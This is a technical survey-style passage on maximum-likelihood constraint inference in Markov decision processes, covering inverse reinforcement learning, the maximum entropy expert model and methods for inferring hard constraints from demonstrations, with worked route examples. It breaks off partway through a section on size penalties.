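# Maximum-likelihood constraint inference in Markov decision processes

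## Decision processes, noisy experts and hard constraints

Maximum-likelihood constraint inference is a family of methods for inferring which rules or physical limits an expert was under from recordings of the expert at work. The observer already knows the task and how performance is scored. When the expert repeatedly passes up higher-scoring choices, the observer looks for the prohibition that best explains why. Scobee and Sastry (2019) gave the approach its name and basic form in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They combined the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice, with a 2008 model of experts who usually, but not always, choose well.

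### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task as a series of choices. At each time step, the agent is in a state s and picks an available action a. The action earns a reward R(s, a) and moves the agent to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The Markov property means that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Scobee and Sastry use finite sets of states and actions, add a probability distribution over starting states, and give each state-action pair a set of features (quantities such as the distance covered). They derive their method for deterministic dynamics, where each action in a given state has only one possible next state.

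A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete run through the process: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its total reward is

R(ξ) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ),

where the sum runs from t = 0 to the horizon T, the last time step that counts. The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards if it is below 1 and leaves them alone if it equals 1. In many tasks a run stops before any fixed horizon, because the agent has reached its goal. A policy π(a | s, t) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s at time t. A trajectory that the observer has recorded from the expert is a demonstration.

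### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy that earns as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it optimal. Kalman raised a version of the question for control systems in 1964, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, brought it to MDPs. The trouble is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. If every action earns zero, every policy is optimal, so the zero reward "explains" any expert at all. More data does not cure this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an agent whose choices are partly random and assumed that the observer knows the agent's policy exactly. They proved that for any function v(s) whatever, the reward

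R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces that same policy, where λ sets how random the agent's choices are and the sum runs over next states s′. Counting shows why. With n states and k actions the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free.

Constraint inference avoids this ambiguity by taking the reward as given. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that it is hard to tell whether an expert is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both, so they fix the reward and learn only the constraint. The assumption that the reward is known is strong but often natural. For example, an observer may know that a driver wants to arrive soon but not which roads are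 closed.

### Hard constraints, penalties and soft constraints

Scobee and Sastry illustrate constraints with a car. A general-purpose MDP, meant to cover any car, might include speeds up to 500 km/h as states and accelerations up to 12 m/s² as actions. This is the nominal MDP, the observer's model of the task before any unknown constraint is added. A particular car, however, may be on a road with a speed limit of 100 km/h and have an engine that manages at most 4 m/s². The speed limit is a legal constraint on states, and the engine limit is a physical constraint on actions. If the driver obeys the law, no trajectory of this car violates either one. An observer who watches only the driving sees that some behaviour the nominal MDP allows never occurs, but cannot tell from this alone whether the law or the engine prevents it.

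Formally, a hard constraint is a set C of state-action pairs that may never occur, whatever reward they would bring. The smallest building blocks, or minimal constraints, come in three kinds:

- a state constraint contains every pair whose state is sᵢ;
- an action constraint contains every pair whose action is aᵢ;
- a feature constraint contains every pair for which feature φᵢ is above zero.

Larger constraints are unions of minimal ones. The speed limit, for example, combines one minimal constraint for each speed above 100 km/h in the model.

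A reward penalty can produce the same behaviour as a hard constraint in one setting and different behaviour in another. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) gives an example. The shortest path to a goal earns a reward of 10 and passes through a certain state, while the second shortest earns 9 and avoids it. The expert always takes the second path. An observer could conclude that the state is forbidden, or that visiting it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5, which would reduce the first path's reward to 8.5. Now suppose that the second path earns only 8 in a new environment. An agent with the penalty would take the shortest path, while an agent with the constraint would still avoid it. A penalty above 2 would have prevented this, but the observer can infer from the demonstrations only that the penalty exceeds 1.

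Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on four grid worlds in which an agent had to reach a target square while avoiding forbidden ones. They learned either a correction to the reward or a separate constraint cost from an expert in a source version of each grid, then transferred it to a target version. There, the goal reward rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the grid, and the chance of a random move doubled from 5% to 10%. The reward corrections took fewer iterations to learn but led to unsafe policies in the target grids, while the constraint costs kept the agent out of the forbidden squares. A large rise in the goal reward can easily outweigh a fixed penalty, so the test was hard on the reward corrections. The paper's safety guarantee for hard constraints also covers only the prohibited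 behaviour that the two environments share.

Soft constraints are different again, because they tolerate individual violations. Gaurav and colleagues take the rule that an agent may use no more than 3 units of energy. Read as a hard constraint, it applies to every single trajectory. Read as a soft constraint, it applies to the average over trajectories, so that a run using 5 units is acceptable if enough others use less than 3. The usual formal setting is the constrained MDP, which adds to the reward a cost c(s, a) and a threshold ε, and requires

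E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε.

If costs are never negative and ε = 0, the average can meet the threshold only if every trajectory with positive probability has zero cost, so the soft constraint becomes a hard one. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also includes an intermediate version, which requires the total cost of a run to stay below its threshold with probability 1. The energy budget, read strictly, is a constraint of this type. It fits the definition of a hard constraint as a set of state-action pairs only if the state includes how much energy the agent has used.

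Limits on an average can also require behaviour that no reward function can guarantee. Suppose a fast route carries one unit of risk, a slow route carries none, and average risk must not exceed one half. The best policy takes the fast route half the time. Any reward that makes this mixture optimal must value the two routes equally, so always taking the fast route is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved more generally, in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, that in some constrained MDPs every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return makes some unsafe policies optimal.

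The meaning of "soft constraint" varies between papers. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), it is a rule with a numerical cost for breaking it, and the agent tries to keep the total cost low. This is closer to a reward penalty than to a limit on an average. Scobee and Sastry's likelihood method covers only hard constraints.

### The maximum entropy model of a noisy expert

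Because real experts are imperfect, a single demonstration of a second-best route doesn't prove that something ruled out the best one, as it would with a perfect expert. The observer needs to know how surprising a second-best choice is. For this, Scobee and Sastry use a model from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, who wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers.

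Ziebart and colleagues described each trajectory by its feature counts f(ξ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and looked for a probability distribution over trajectories whose average counts match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions do. They chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ), because it adds no preference among paths beyond what the matching requires. The form of the answer follows from a short calculation. Give the feature condition a vector of multipliers θ, give the condition that probabilities sum to 1 a multiplier ν, and set the derivative with respect to P(ξ) to zero:

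−log P(ξ) − 1 + θ·f(ξ) + ν = 0.

So P(ξ) is proportional to exp(θ·f(ξ)), and θ·f(ξ) plays the part of the trajectory's reward. Scobee and Sastry write the result for a known reward and add a rationality parameter β, which expresses how strongly the demonstrator favours higher reward:

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(β R(ξ′)).

The sum runs over all allowed trajectories ξ′ up to the horizon, and any other trajectory has probability zero. Dividing by the partition function Z turns the weights exp(β R) into probabilities that add up to 1.

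Under this model, the ratio between the probabilities of any two allowed trajectories is exp(β(R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂))). Allowed trajectories with equal rewards are therefore equally likely, and adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward does not change their probabilities. A penalty makes a trajectory less likely but never impossible, whereas a hard constraint gives it zero probability by removing it from the sum.

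The maximum entropy model also has the advantage of comparing whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues contrast it with an older model, in which the agent weighs the actions available at each junction by the best reward still obtainable after each. For example, three equally good paths might lead from A to B, one leaving A by its own road and the other two sharing a road before they split. The older model gives the first path 50% and the others 25% each, only because of where the fork lies. The maximum entropy model gives each path a third. This helps constraint inference, because an observer who expected half the traffic on the first path could mistake a third for a sign of a prohibition.

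Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, representing the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most probable path under their model shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gain in route prediction was small, but the average log probability of the actual paths improved more clearly, from −7.91 under the junction-by-junction model to −6.85, and constraint inference relies on these probabilities. However, they had fitted the reward to these same drivers, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the model works when the observer has assumed the reward.

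At β = 0, reward has no influence and every allowed trajectory is equally likely. Choosing at random at every junction would instead bring back the 50–25–25 split. As β grows, probability concentrates on the trajectory with the highest reward, and in the limit the demonstrator is a perfect optimiser. If several trajectories tie for best, they share the probability equally. Scobee and Sastry drop β from their formulas by folding it into the reward, since doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. The meaning of β varies between papers. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses it for the weight on entropy, so a large β there means a more random agent.

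All this holds exactly only for deterministic dynamics. When actions have random outcomes, a trajectory's probability depends on chance as well as the agent's choices. Later work replaces the formula with maximum causal entropy, in which each action depends only on what the agent has seen so far.

### Four routes to the same place

In an invented example, a traveller at a junction must reach a town across a river valley. The traveller can go over a bridge, across a field, through a tunnel or over a hill. Each choice leads with certainty along its route to the town, so there are exactly four trajectories. Each trajectory's reward is minus the number of hours it takes, which gives −1, −2, −3 and −4.

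With β = 1, the weights are e⁻¹ = 0.368, e⁻² = 0.135, e⁻³ = 0.050 and e⁻⁴ = 0.018. They add up to Z = 0.571, and dividing each weight by Z gives the probabilities in the middle column below. The outer columns show the probabilities when the same traveller ignores reward and when the traveller cares strongly about it.

| Route | Reward | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | −1 | 0.250 | 0.644 | 0.993 |
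| Field | −2 | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.007 |
| Tunnel | −3 | 0.250 | 0.087 | below 0.001 |
| Hill | −4 | 0.250 | 0.032 | below 0.001 |

Now suppose the observer believes all four routes are open, takes β to be 1, and watches an expert cross the field on each of ten trips. One such trip is unremarkable, with a probability of 0.237, but ten in a row have a probability of about one in 1.8 million if the trips are independent.

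Changing β does not help much. Raising it shifts probability towards the bridge, and lowering it far enough shifts probability towards the tunnel and the hill. The field's probability is highest at a β of roughly 0.42, where it is still only 0.277. Noise in the expert's choices therefore cannot explain why the expert always takes the field, so the list of open routes is probably wrong. A closed bridge would explain much of the expert's behaviour. A ban on every route except the field would fit the record even better, but it is much less plausible.

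## Constraints inferred from better paths not taken (2018)

The traveller who always crosses the field is easier to interpret if experts never make mistakes. A single two-hour trip across the field then proves that something rules out the one-hour route over the bridge. It is not evidence about the tunnel or the hill, which an optimal traveller would not take even if they were allowed. Chou, Berenson and Ozay made this argument precise in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) and built an algorithm on it.

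### The argument from optimality

Chou and colleagues work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. They assume that the observer knows the cost function of each task, how the robot moves, the limits on its controls, and where it starts and finishes. The observer does not know the unsafe set A, a region that the robot must avoid in every task. For an optimal demonstration ξ*, they define the set

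T(ξ*) = {ξ : c(ξ) < c(ξ*), and ξ obeys every known constraint}.

Every trajectory in T(ξ*) must enter A. If one stayed outside A, it would be a permitted way to do the task at a lower cost than ξ*, so ξ* would not be optimal. Since A is the same in every task, the observer can pool evidence from demonstrations with different starts, goals and costs.

Safe demonstrations thus provide examples of unsafe behaviour without anyone having to perform it. However, the observer knows that a better trajectory enters the unsafe set but doesn't know where it does so.

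### From cheaper trajectories to an integer program

There may be infinitely many lower-cost trajectories, so Chou and colleagues sample them with a procedure called hit-and-run, which treats a whole trajectory as one point in a high-dimensional space. Starting from the demonstration, the procedure picks a random direction, finds which points along that line belong to T(ξ*), moves to a random one of them and repeats. In the long run, the samples cover the set evenly. For a robot with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, a quadratic equation gives the ends of each line segment. In harder cases, the procedure has to search along the line by trial and error and takes longer to cover the set.

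The next step divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a number O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The trajectories then impose two kinds of condition:

- for each demonstration, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits equals 0;
- for each cheaper trajectory, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is at least 1.

An integer-programming solver looks for zeros and ones that meet all the conditions. Any solution gives an unsafe set that fits the data.

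A three-cell version of the valley, also invented, illustrates the program. Suppose the one-hour route crosses a causeway and then the bridge, while the two-hour route crosses only the field. The expert crosses the field, so O(field) = 0, which leaves four of the 2³ = 8 possible unsafe sets. The expert passed up the faster route, so O(causeway) + O(bridge) ≥ 1, which leaves three: the causeway alone, the bridge alone, or both. Later the expert crosses the causeway to visit a mill between it and the bridge. Now O(causeway) = 0, so O(bridge) must be 1, and the observer can conclude that only the bridge is unsafe.

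Long detours from the demonstration give little information about which cells are unsafe. If a lower-cost trajectory passes through n unvisited cells, at least one of them must be unsafe, but this rules out only one of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of safe and unsafe cells. Chou and colleagues therefore also alter short stretches of a demonstration and keep the rest fixed. If an altered trajectory has a lower cost and only one new cell, that cell must be unsafe. Altering short stretches works when the total cost is the sum of the step costs, because a lower-cost stretch then always makes a lower-cost trajectory.

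### What the demonstrations can settle

To find which cells are certainly unsafe, the observer constrains each unvisited cell in turn to be safe and reruns the solver. If no solution remains, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. This happens exactly when some better trajectory passes through that cell and otherwise only through cells that demonstrations have shown to be safe. All other unvisited cells stay ambiguous.

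Even perfect demonstrations are limited in what they can reveal. Chou and colleagues prove that if the robot moves at most a distance Δx per step, every state that the observer can prove unsafe lies within Δx of the edge of the unsafe set. A trajectory that goes deeper must also cross this outer part, which alone could explain why the trajectory is unsafe. What the observer can learn also depends on the cost function. If cost is path length, the observer learns nothing about unsafe cells from a straight demonstration, since no path is shorter.

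In the grid version, no unvisited cell can be proved safe. Marking an extra cell unsafe never violates a condition that requires at least one unsafe cell, so the observer can always declare everything off the demonstrated paths unsafe. A longer account, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019), avoids this problem by assuming a shape for the unsafe set. For example, if the unsafe set is a single interval on a line, the expert has visited points 2 and 8, and a cheaper trajectory visits only points between them, then the interval must include one of those points but neither 2 nor 8. Everything below 2 and above 8 is therefore safe. This proof fails if the assumed shape is wrong. Assuming a shape also avoids the need for a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

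The 2018 paper measured how much the lower-cost trajectories help narrow down the possible unsafe sets in a 5-by-5 grid, with a U-shaped unsafe region and path length as the cost. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possible unsafe sets. The table shows how many remain.

| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
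| With cheaper trajectories | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three sets differ only in two cells, at least one of which must be unsafe. The ambiguity is the same as with the causeway and the bridge, but here no further trip can resolve it, because no task on this grid has a better path through just one of the two cells.

To choose among the sets that remain, the observer can define an "energy" function that assigns a number to every possible unsafe set, then use the solver to find the set with the lowest energy. Chou and colleagues used a function that is lower when neighbouring cells have the same label, and recovered a U-shaped region without error for a simple simulated robot.

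### Experts who are only nearly optimal

Real demonstrations rarely have the lowest possible cost. Suppose an expert's cost c is at most 1 + δ times the optimum. The optimum is then at least c/(1 + δ), so any trajectory cheaper than that must be unsafe. In the valley example, δ = 0.5 puts the cut-off for a two-hour trip at one hour and twenty minutes, so the one-hour route still counts as unsafe. With δ = 1 the cut-off is one hour, so we can no longer conclude that the one-hour route is unsafe.

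Chou and colleagues offer a less strict alternative for trajectories that cost between c/(1 + δ) and c. The observer assigns each one a probability p of being unsafe, lets O(z) take any value from 0 to 1, and requires the values along the trajectory to add up to at least p. They tested this on people steering a simulated car around an obstacle. Trajectories whose cost was more than 10% below the demonstration's were treated as certainly unsafe, and p fell linearly to zero as the cost rose to the demonstration's. The error was the largest in any of their experiments. They chose the linear form by hand, without a model of how people err.

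### The same argument with learned dynamics (2026)

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, applied the argument to robots whose dynamics the observer does not know. They represented the constraint by a neural network, so it could have any shape, and trained a second network on the demonstrations to predict the robot's next state. They took 24-step stretches of the demonstrations, made 64 variants of each by adding random noise to the expert's actions, and predicted where each variant would lead.

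A variant may do well for 24 steps and end in a hopeless position. Zhang and colleagues therefore score it by

Σₕ γʰ R(sₕ, aₕ) + γᴴ V(s_H),

where the sum runs over the H = 24 steps and V estimates the reward still to come from the final state. They keep the variants that score higher than the expert's own actions. If the expert is optimal, the predicted dynamics are exact and V is the best value obtainable under the constraint, then every such variant must break the constraint within the stretch. Otherwise the expert could have followed the variant, continued in the best permitted way and earned more.

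None of these assumptions holds exactly, so they compared the selected variants with the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the variants contained a real violation, but this is less impressive in tasks where violations are common anyway. In a walking task, the selected variants broke the constraint only 1.31 times as often per step as the benchmark's ordinary suboptimal data. In a task with a speed limit for a four-legged robot, the ratio was 3.75.

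Training pushes the constraint network's average output above a threshold on each selected variant. It also uses conditions based on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker equations, which hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. If the expert could still gain by changing course slightly, a constraint must be preventing it. Both parts were necessary. Trained on the better variants alone, the network rejected every transition in the suboptimal data, although between 26% and 77% of them were safe, depending on the task. This was the same useless solution that the grid program produced, in which everything is unsafe. Trained on the demonstrations and optimality conditions alone, the network was too permissive in four of the five tasks. The average gap between the share of transitions it accepted and the correct share was 53 percentage points with the variants alone, 23 with the optimality conditions alone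 and 12 with both.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method mainly with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also needs trajectories that may violate the constraint. In four two-dimensional mazes, they measured the overlap between the inferred and true unsafe regions, divided by the regions' combined area. Their method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE, an imitation method adapted for the comparison. For every method, they marked the 15% of positions with the highest scores as unsafe, so the test measures how well a method locates the unsafe region but not how well it estimates the region's size.

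In the five robot tasks, policies trained with the new constraints committed 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than policies trained with ICSDICE's constraints, but earned less reward in three tasks. Although the constraint network learned only from safe demonstrations, the policies in this test also learned from the suboptimal data after the network had filtered it.

### Scoring rules by probability

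The integer program separates possible unsafe sets from impossible ones, but it does not estimate how likely each possible set is. Two other groups were using probabilities at about the same time, with different kinds of evidence.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, infer a specification, a yes-or-no rule about a whole trajectory. In their example, a robot on a grid must reach a charging tile without touching lava, and if it has stepped in water, it must dry off before charging. The drying rule depends on the past, so a list of forbidden state-action pairs can express it only if the state records whether the robot is wet.

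Let p be the share of demonstrations that satisfy a rule, and q the probability that an agent acting at random would satisfy it. With N demonstrations and all rules equally plausible beforehand, the probability of the rule is roughly proportional to

exp(N [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))])

if p is at least q, and is zero otherwise. When all the demonstrations satisfy the rule, this reduces to (1/q)ᴺ. With five demonstrations, a rule that random behaviour satisfies 10% of the time therefore scores 5⁵ = 3,125 times as high as one that it satisfies half the time. A demonstration that breaks the rule lowers the score but does not eliminate the rule.

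If the same demonstrations satisfy two rules and one is stricter, the stricter one always scores at least as high, so the search can skip many candidates. In a test with five demonstrations and 930 candidate rules, the algorithm computed q for only 172 rules and found the rule about drying off in about 95 seconds.

The preference for strict rules becomes a problem if any rule can be a candidate, because the highest-scoring rule would then allow the demonstrated trajectories and nothing else. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues excluded such rules by generating their candidates from a small grammar. The score also ignores reward, so a rule does not score higher when the expert takes a much longer route to obey it.

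McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, learned from the moments when a human supervisor intervenes. In their model, the supervisor steps in when a robot car seems about to leave the region from which it can still avoid an obstacle. People may misjudge this region, for instance by underestimating how sharply the car can turn. For each of several maximum turning rates, McPherson and colleagues computed a candidate region and a function that gives the safety margin at every state. They assumed that a supervisor aims to intervene at the same margin each time, with normally distributed errors, and chose the region that made the recorded interventions most likely. When the mean and variance of the margin are also fitted, this is the region whose margins vary least between interventions.

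In a test of the learned region, 12 people supervised simulated robots. Robots that kept to the region prompted an average of 7.31 needless interventions per trial, compared with 12.54 for robots that used the true dynamics (p = 0.0328). Robots that treated every obstacle as twice its real size prompted 4.68, which did not differ significantly from 7.31. Fitting the region to the person helped, but the study gives no reason to prefer it to a generous fixed margin.

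### Many explanations and no ranking

Scobee and Sastry pointed out that Chou and colleagues offer no principle for choosing the energy function, which can rank the unsafe sets that fit the demonstrations. After seeing a single trip across the field, an observer could infer that the causeway, the bridge or both were closed, and could add the tunnel and the hill without contradicting the demonstration. An energy function that counts closed cells would favour a single closure, while one that favours giving neighbouring cells the same label might favour closing both the causeway and the bridge. The demonstrations don't determine which function is right. In 2019, Scobee and Sastry proposed ranking constraints by how probable they make the recorded behaviour, given the known reward.

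## How a constraint changes the likelihood of demonstrations (2019)

To rank constraints by how probable they make the demonstrations, the observer must work out how the expert would act under each one. Scobee and Sastry posted their method in 2019 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020. They treat a constraint as the removal of actions from the MDP. This reduces the set of possible trajectories and so changes the probability of each one that remains.

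### States, actions and features on one scale

Minimal constraints on states, actions and features are all sets of state-action pairs. But features come in different units, such as miles, litres or left turns, so the observer can't compare their raw totals. Scobee and Sastry therefore replace each feature with an indicator, which equals 1 if a state-action pair has any positive amount of the feature and 0 otherwise. They also add an indicator for each state and each action. An MDP with k features, |S| states and |A| actions has k + |S| + |A| indicators, and each minimal constraint requires one of them to stay at zero for the whole run. The observer can then compare candidate constraints by how likely an unconstrained expert is to trigger each one's indicator at least once.

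Suppose the bridge and the tunnel in the valley example both charge a toll. "The bridge is closed" is a state constraint, while "the traveller never pays a toll" is a feature constraint that rules out both the bridge and the tunnel. The indicators allow the two constraints to be compared directly as rival explanations.

### Removing actions and avoiding dead ends

To add a constraint C to an MDP, Scobee and Sastry remove from each state s every action a for which the pair (s, a) belongs to C. If A(s) is the original set of actions in state s, the new set is

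A_C(s) = {a ∈ A(s) : (s, a) ∉ C}.

The states, transitions, features and reward stay the same. The result is the constrained MDP.

A state constraint removes every action from the constrained state. An action constraint can do the same to a state where that action was the only one available. An agent in such an empty state has no permitted way to continue, so any trajectory that visits one is invalid. In a deterministic MDP, the agent knows where each action leads and will not choose one that ends in an empty state. Scobee and Sastry therefore remove those actions too, which may empty further states, and repeat the process until nothing changes.

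For example, suppose the one-hour route begins on a one-way causeway that leads only to the bridge. Closing the bridge leaves no actions available on the bridge, so the move from the causeway onto it must be removed. The causeway then has no actions left, so the move from the junction onto the causeway must be removed too. The process stops at the junction, which still has moves to the field, the tunnel and the hill.

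Closing the causeway would have eliminated the same route. An observer who sees only complete, permitted trips cannot tell whether the causeway, the bridge or both are closed, because all three possibilities give every trip the same probability. The likelihood therefore leaves the same ambiguity as the integer program of 2018.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) that the ambiguity is general. They compare an expert who avoids only the failure set, such as the position of a tree, with one who also avoids every state from which hitting the tree is inevitable. Control engineers call this larger set a backward reachable tube. The two experts have the same optimal policies, because any policy that enters the larger set goes on to fail. Safe demonstrations alone therefore cannot show which set the expert was avoiding.

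The larger set depends on the vehicle as well as the tree. Qadri and colleagues simulated an agile car and a less agile one, each steering around a circular obstacle on about 200 tasks, and computed the region from which each car was bound to crash. They then used a different algorithm from Scobee and Sastry's to learn a constraint from each car's demonstrations, and each constraint resembled the region computed for that car. The agile car could steer away so quickly that its region was nearly the same as the obstacle, while the less agile car's constraint also covered places from which it could no longer avoid a crash.

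This matters when an observer reuses a constraint elsewhere. If engineers later build a road from the causeway to the field, an observer who has marked the causeway as forbidden will avoid it needlessly. Likewise, an agile car that inherits a less agile car's constraint will avoid states from which it could have escaped. Passing a constraint from a moderately agile car to a less agile one does not cause needless caution, although Qadri and colleagues expect it to. Any state that dooms the more agile car also dooms the less agile one, which must avoid it anyway. To reduce needless caution, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several vehicles and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid, but they did not test this.

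### Generic and baseline models

The inferred constraints are differences from the nominal MDP, so their meaning depends on where that model came from. A generic nominal MDP is broad enough to cover many systems, such as a car model that includes speeds up to 500 km/h. Its reward comes from a simple description of the task, such as minimising time or energy. A baseline nominal MDP instead describes one system at a time when the observer understood it well. The observer can learn its reward from behaviour recorded at that time, using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and any constraints inferred later are changes since then. For example, the observer can learn the reward from recordings of people crossing an empty room, then infer from later recordings that someone has added an obstacle.

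A learned reward has the practical advantage that fitting the maximum entropy model sets its scale, so the result already includes β. With "minimise time", the observer has to decide whether an hour's delay lowers the reward by one unit or five. But a constraint that was already in force during the baseline recordings can look like part of the learned reward. The nominal model then predicts that people will avoid the forbidden place anyway, so the observer has little reason to infer a constraint.

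### From Bayes' rule to eliminated mass

The observer wants the constraint C that is most probable given the demonstrations D. By Bayes' rule,

P(C | D) = P(D | C) P(C) / P(D).

The denominator is the same for every C. Scobee and Sastry also assume a uniform prior P(C), so every candidate is equally plausible before the observer sees any behaviour. The most probable constraint is therefore the one that maximises the likelihood P(D | C).

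Under the maximum entropy model, with β folded into the reward, a trajectory ξ that obeys C has probability exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C). A trajectory that breaks C has probability zero. The partition function Z(C) adds up exp(R(ξ)) over only those trajectories that the constrained MDP allows. If N independent demonstrations ξ₁, …, ξ_N all obey C, their probabilities multiply:

P(D | C) = exp(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ.

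The numerator does not depend on C, so the likelihood is proportional to Z(C)⁻ᴺ. The observer should therefore make Z(C) as small as possible without forbidding any demonstration.

Now let m(C) be the eliminated mass, the probability under the nominal model of all the trajectories that C forbids. Those trajectories make up a share m(C) of the nominal partition function Z, so Z(C) = Z × (1 − m(C)). Comparing the likelihoods with and without the constraint gives

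P(D | C) / P(D | no constraint) = [1 / (1 − m(C))]ᴺ.

Among the constraints that contradict no demonstration, the most likely is thus the one with the largest eliminated mass. It forbids as much as possible of the behavior that the observer expected but the expert never showed.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had arrived at a score of the same form, (1/q)ᴺ, for a rule that all the demonstrations satisfy, where q is the probability that an agent acting at random would satisfy the rule. Here q is instead 1 − m(C), the probability that an agent pursuing the known reward would satisfy it. A ban on an attractive route therefore scores higher than a ban on a route few experts would have taken.

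### The four routes again

In the original example, each route is a single trajectory and the expert crosses the field on all ten trips. The table shows how different closures change the probability of this behaviour when β = 1.

| Closed routes | Eliminated mass | Probability of the field on one trip | Probability of ten field trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.237 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Hill | 0.032 | 0.245 | 1 in 1.3 million |
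| Tunnel | 0.087 | 0.259 | 1 in 720,000 |
| Bridge | 0.644 | 0.665 | 1 in 59 |
| Bridge and tunnel | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.28 |
| Bridge, tunnel and hill | 0.763 | 1 | 1 |

Banning the bridge removes 0.644 of the probability and leaves 0.356 for the other routes. The field's probability rises from 0.237 to 0.237/0.356 = 0.665, and the ten trips together become about 30,500 times as probable. On each trip, the probabilities of the field, the tunnel and the hill rise by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change.

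Closing the tunnel also raises the likelihood of the demonstrations a little, even though the tunnel is slower than the field. A noisy expert would sometimes take a slower route, so ten trips that never use the tunnel are weak evidence that it is closed. Under the 2018 argument from optimality, the trips gave no evidence about slower routes, because a perfect expert would never take them.

If the toll ban is a candidate, it ranks above the bridge closure because it counts as a single minimal constraint and eliminates 0.731 of the probability. One demonstrated trip through the tunnel would rule out the toll ban, and the bridge closure would rank first again.

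The demonstrations influence the ranking only by ruling out candidates in this way. The demonstrations' rewards cancel, and the number of trips changes how strongly the evidence favours one candidate over another but not the ranking. If the expert had gone over the hill ten times instead, closing the bridge would still be the best single explanation and would raise the likelihood by the same factor of 30,500. But even with the bridge closed, each trip would have a probability of only 0.090, so this constraint alone would explain the behaviour poorly.

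### Why the likelihood favours forbidding everything else

Closing every route except the field gives the highest likelihood in the table, and it would do so even after a single trip. Adding state-action pairs to a constraint can only remove trajectories, so Z(C) never rises and the likelihood never falls until the constraint contradicts a demonstration. If the hypothesis space contains every possible set of pairs, the method can always reach the highest likelihood by forbidding everything the expert was not seen to do.

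This trivial solution is of little use for planning a new task, since it allows only steps that the expert has already taken. More demonstrations shrink the forbidden set, but anything still unobserved stays forbidden. The uniform prior is part of the cause, because it gives the closure of one bridge the same probability as the closure of every road but one, though most people would find the first far more believable.

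The number of possible constraints is also enormous. The grid on which Scobee and Sastry later tested their algorithm has 81 squares, 8 moves and 3 features. If every move is available in every square, there are 648 state-action pairs and more than 10¹⁹⁵ sets of them. Scobee and Sastry discuss three ways to narrow the choice.

### A library of plausible constraints

An observer who knows the system can list a few candidate constraints in advance. Scobee and Sastry cite the regions that McPherson and colleagues computed for a robot car in 2018, one for each assumed limit on how sharply it could turn. Such a list draws on engineering knowledge and keeps the search small, but if it omits the true constraint, the observer can at best choose an approximation.

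The preference for strict constraints also remains when the candidates come from a library. When the candidates are nested, as those regions are, a larger region always eliminates at least as much probability mass. The likelihood is therefore highest for the largest region that no demonstration enters, whether or not it is the right one. McPherson and colleagues did not face this problem because they had data on a supervisor's interventions. They scored each region by how consistently its safety margin predicted those interventions, which does not automatically favour larger regions.

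### A penalty on size

Another option is to subtract a penalty for each minimal constraint. With a penalty of λ, for example, the observer would maximise

N log[1 / (1 − m(C))] − λ × (number of minimal constraints in C).

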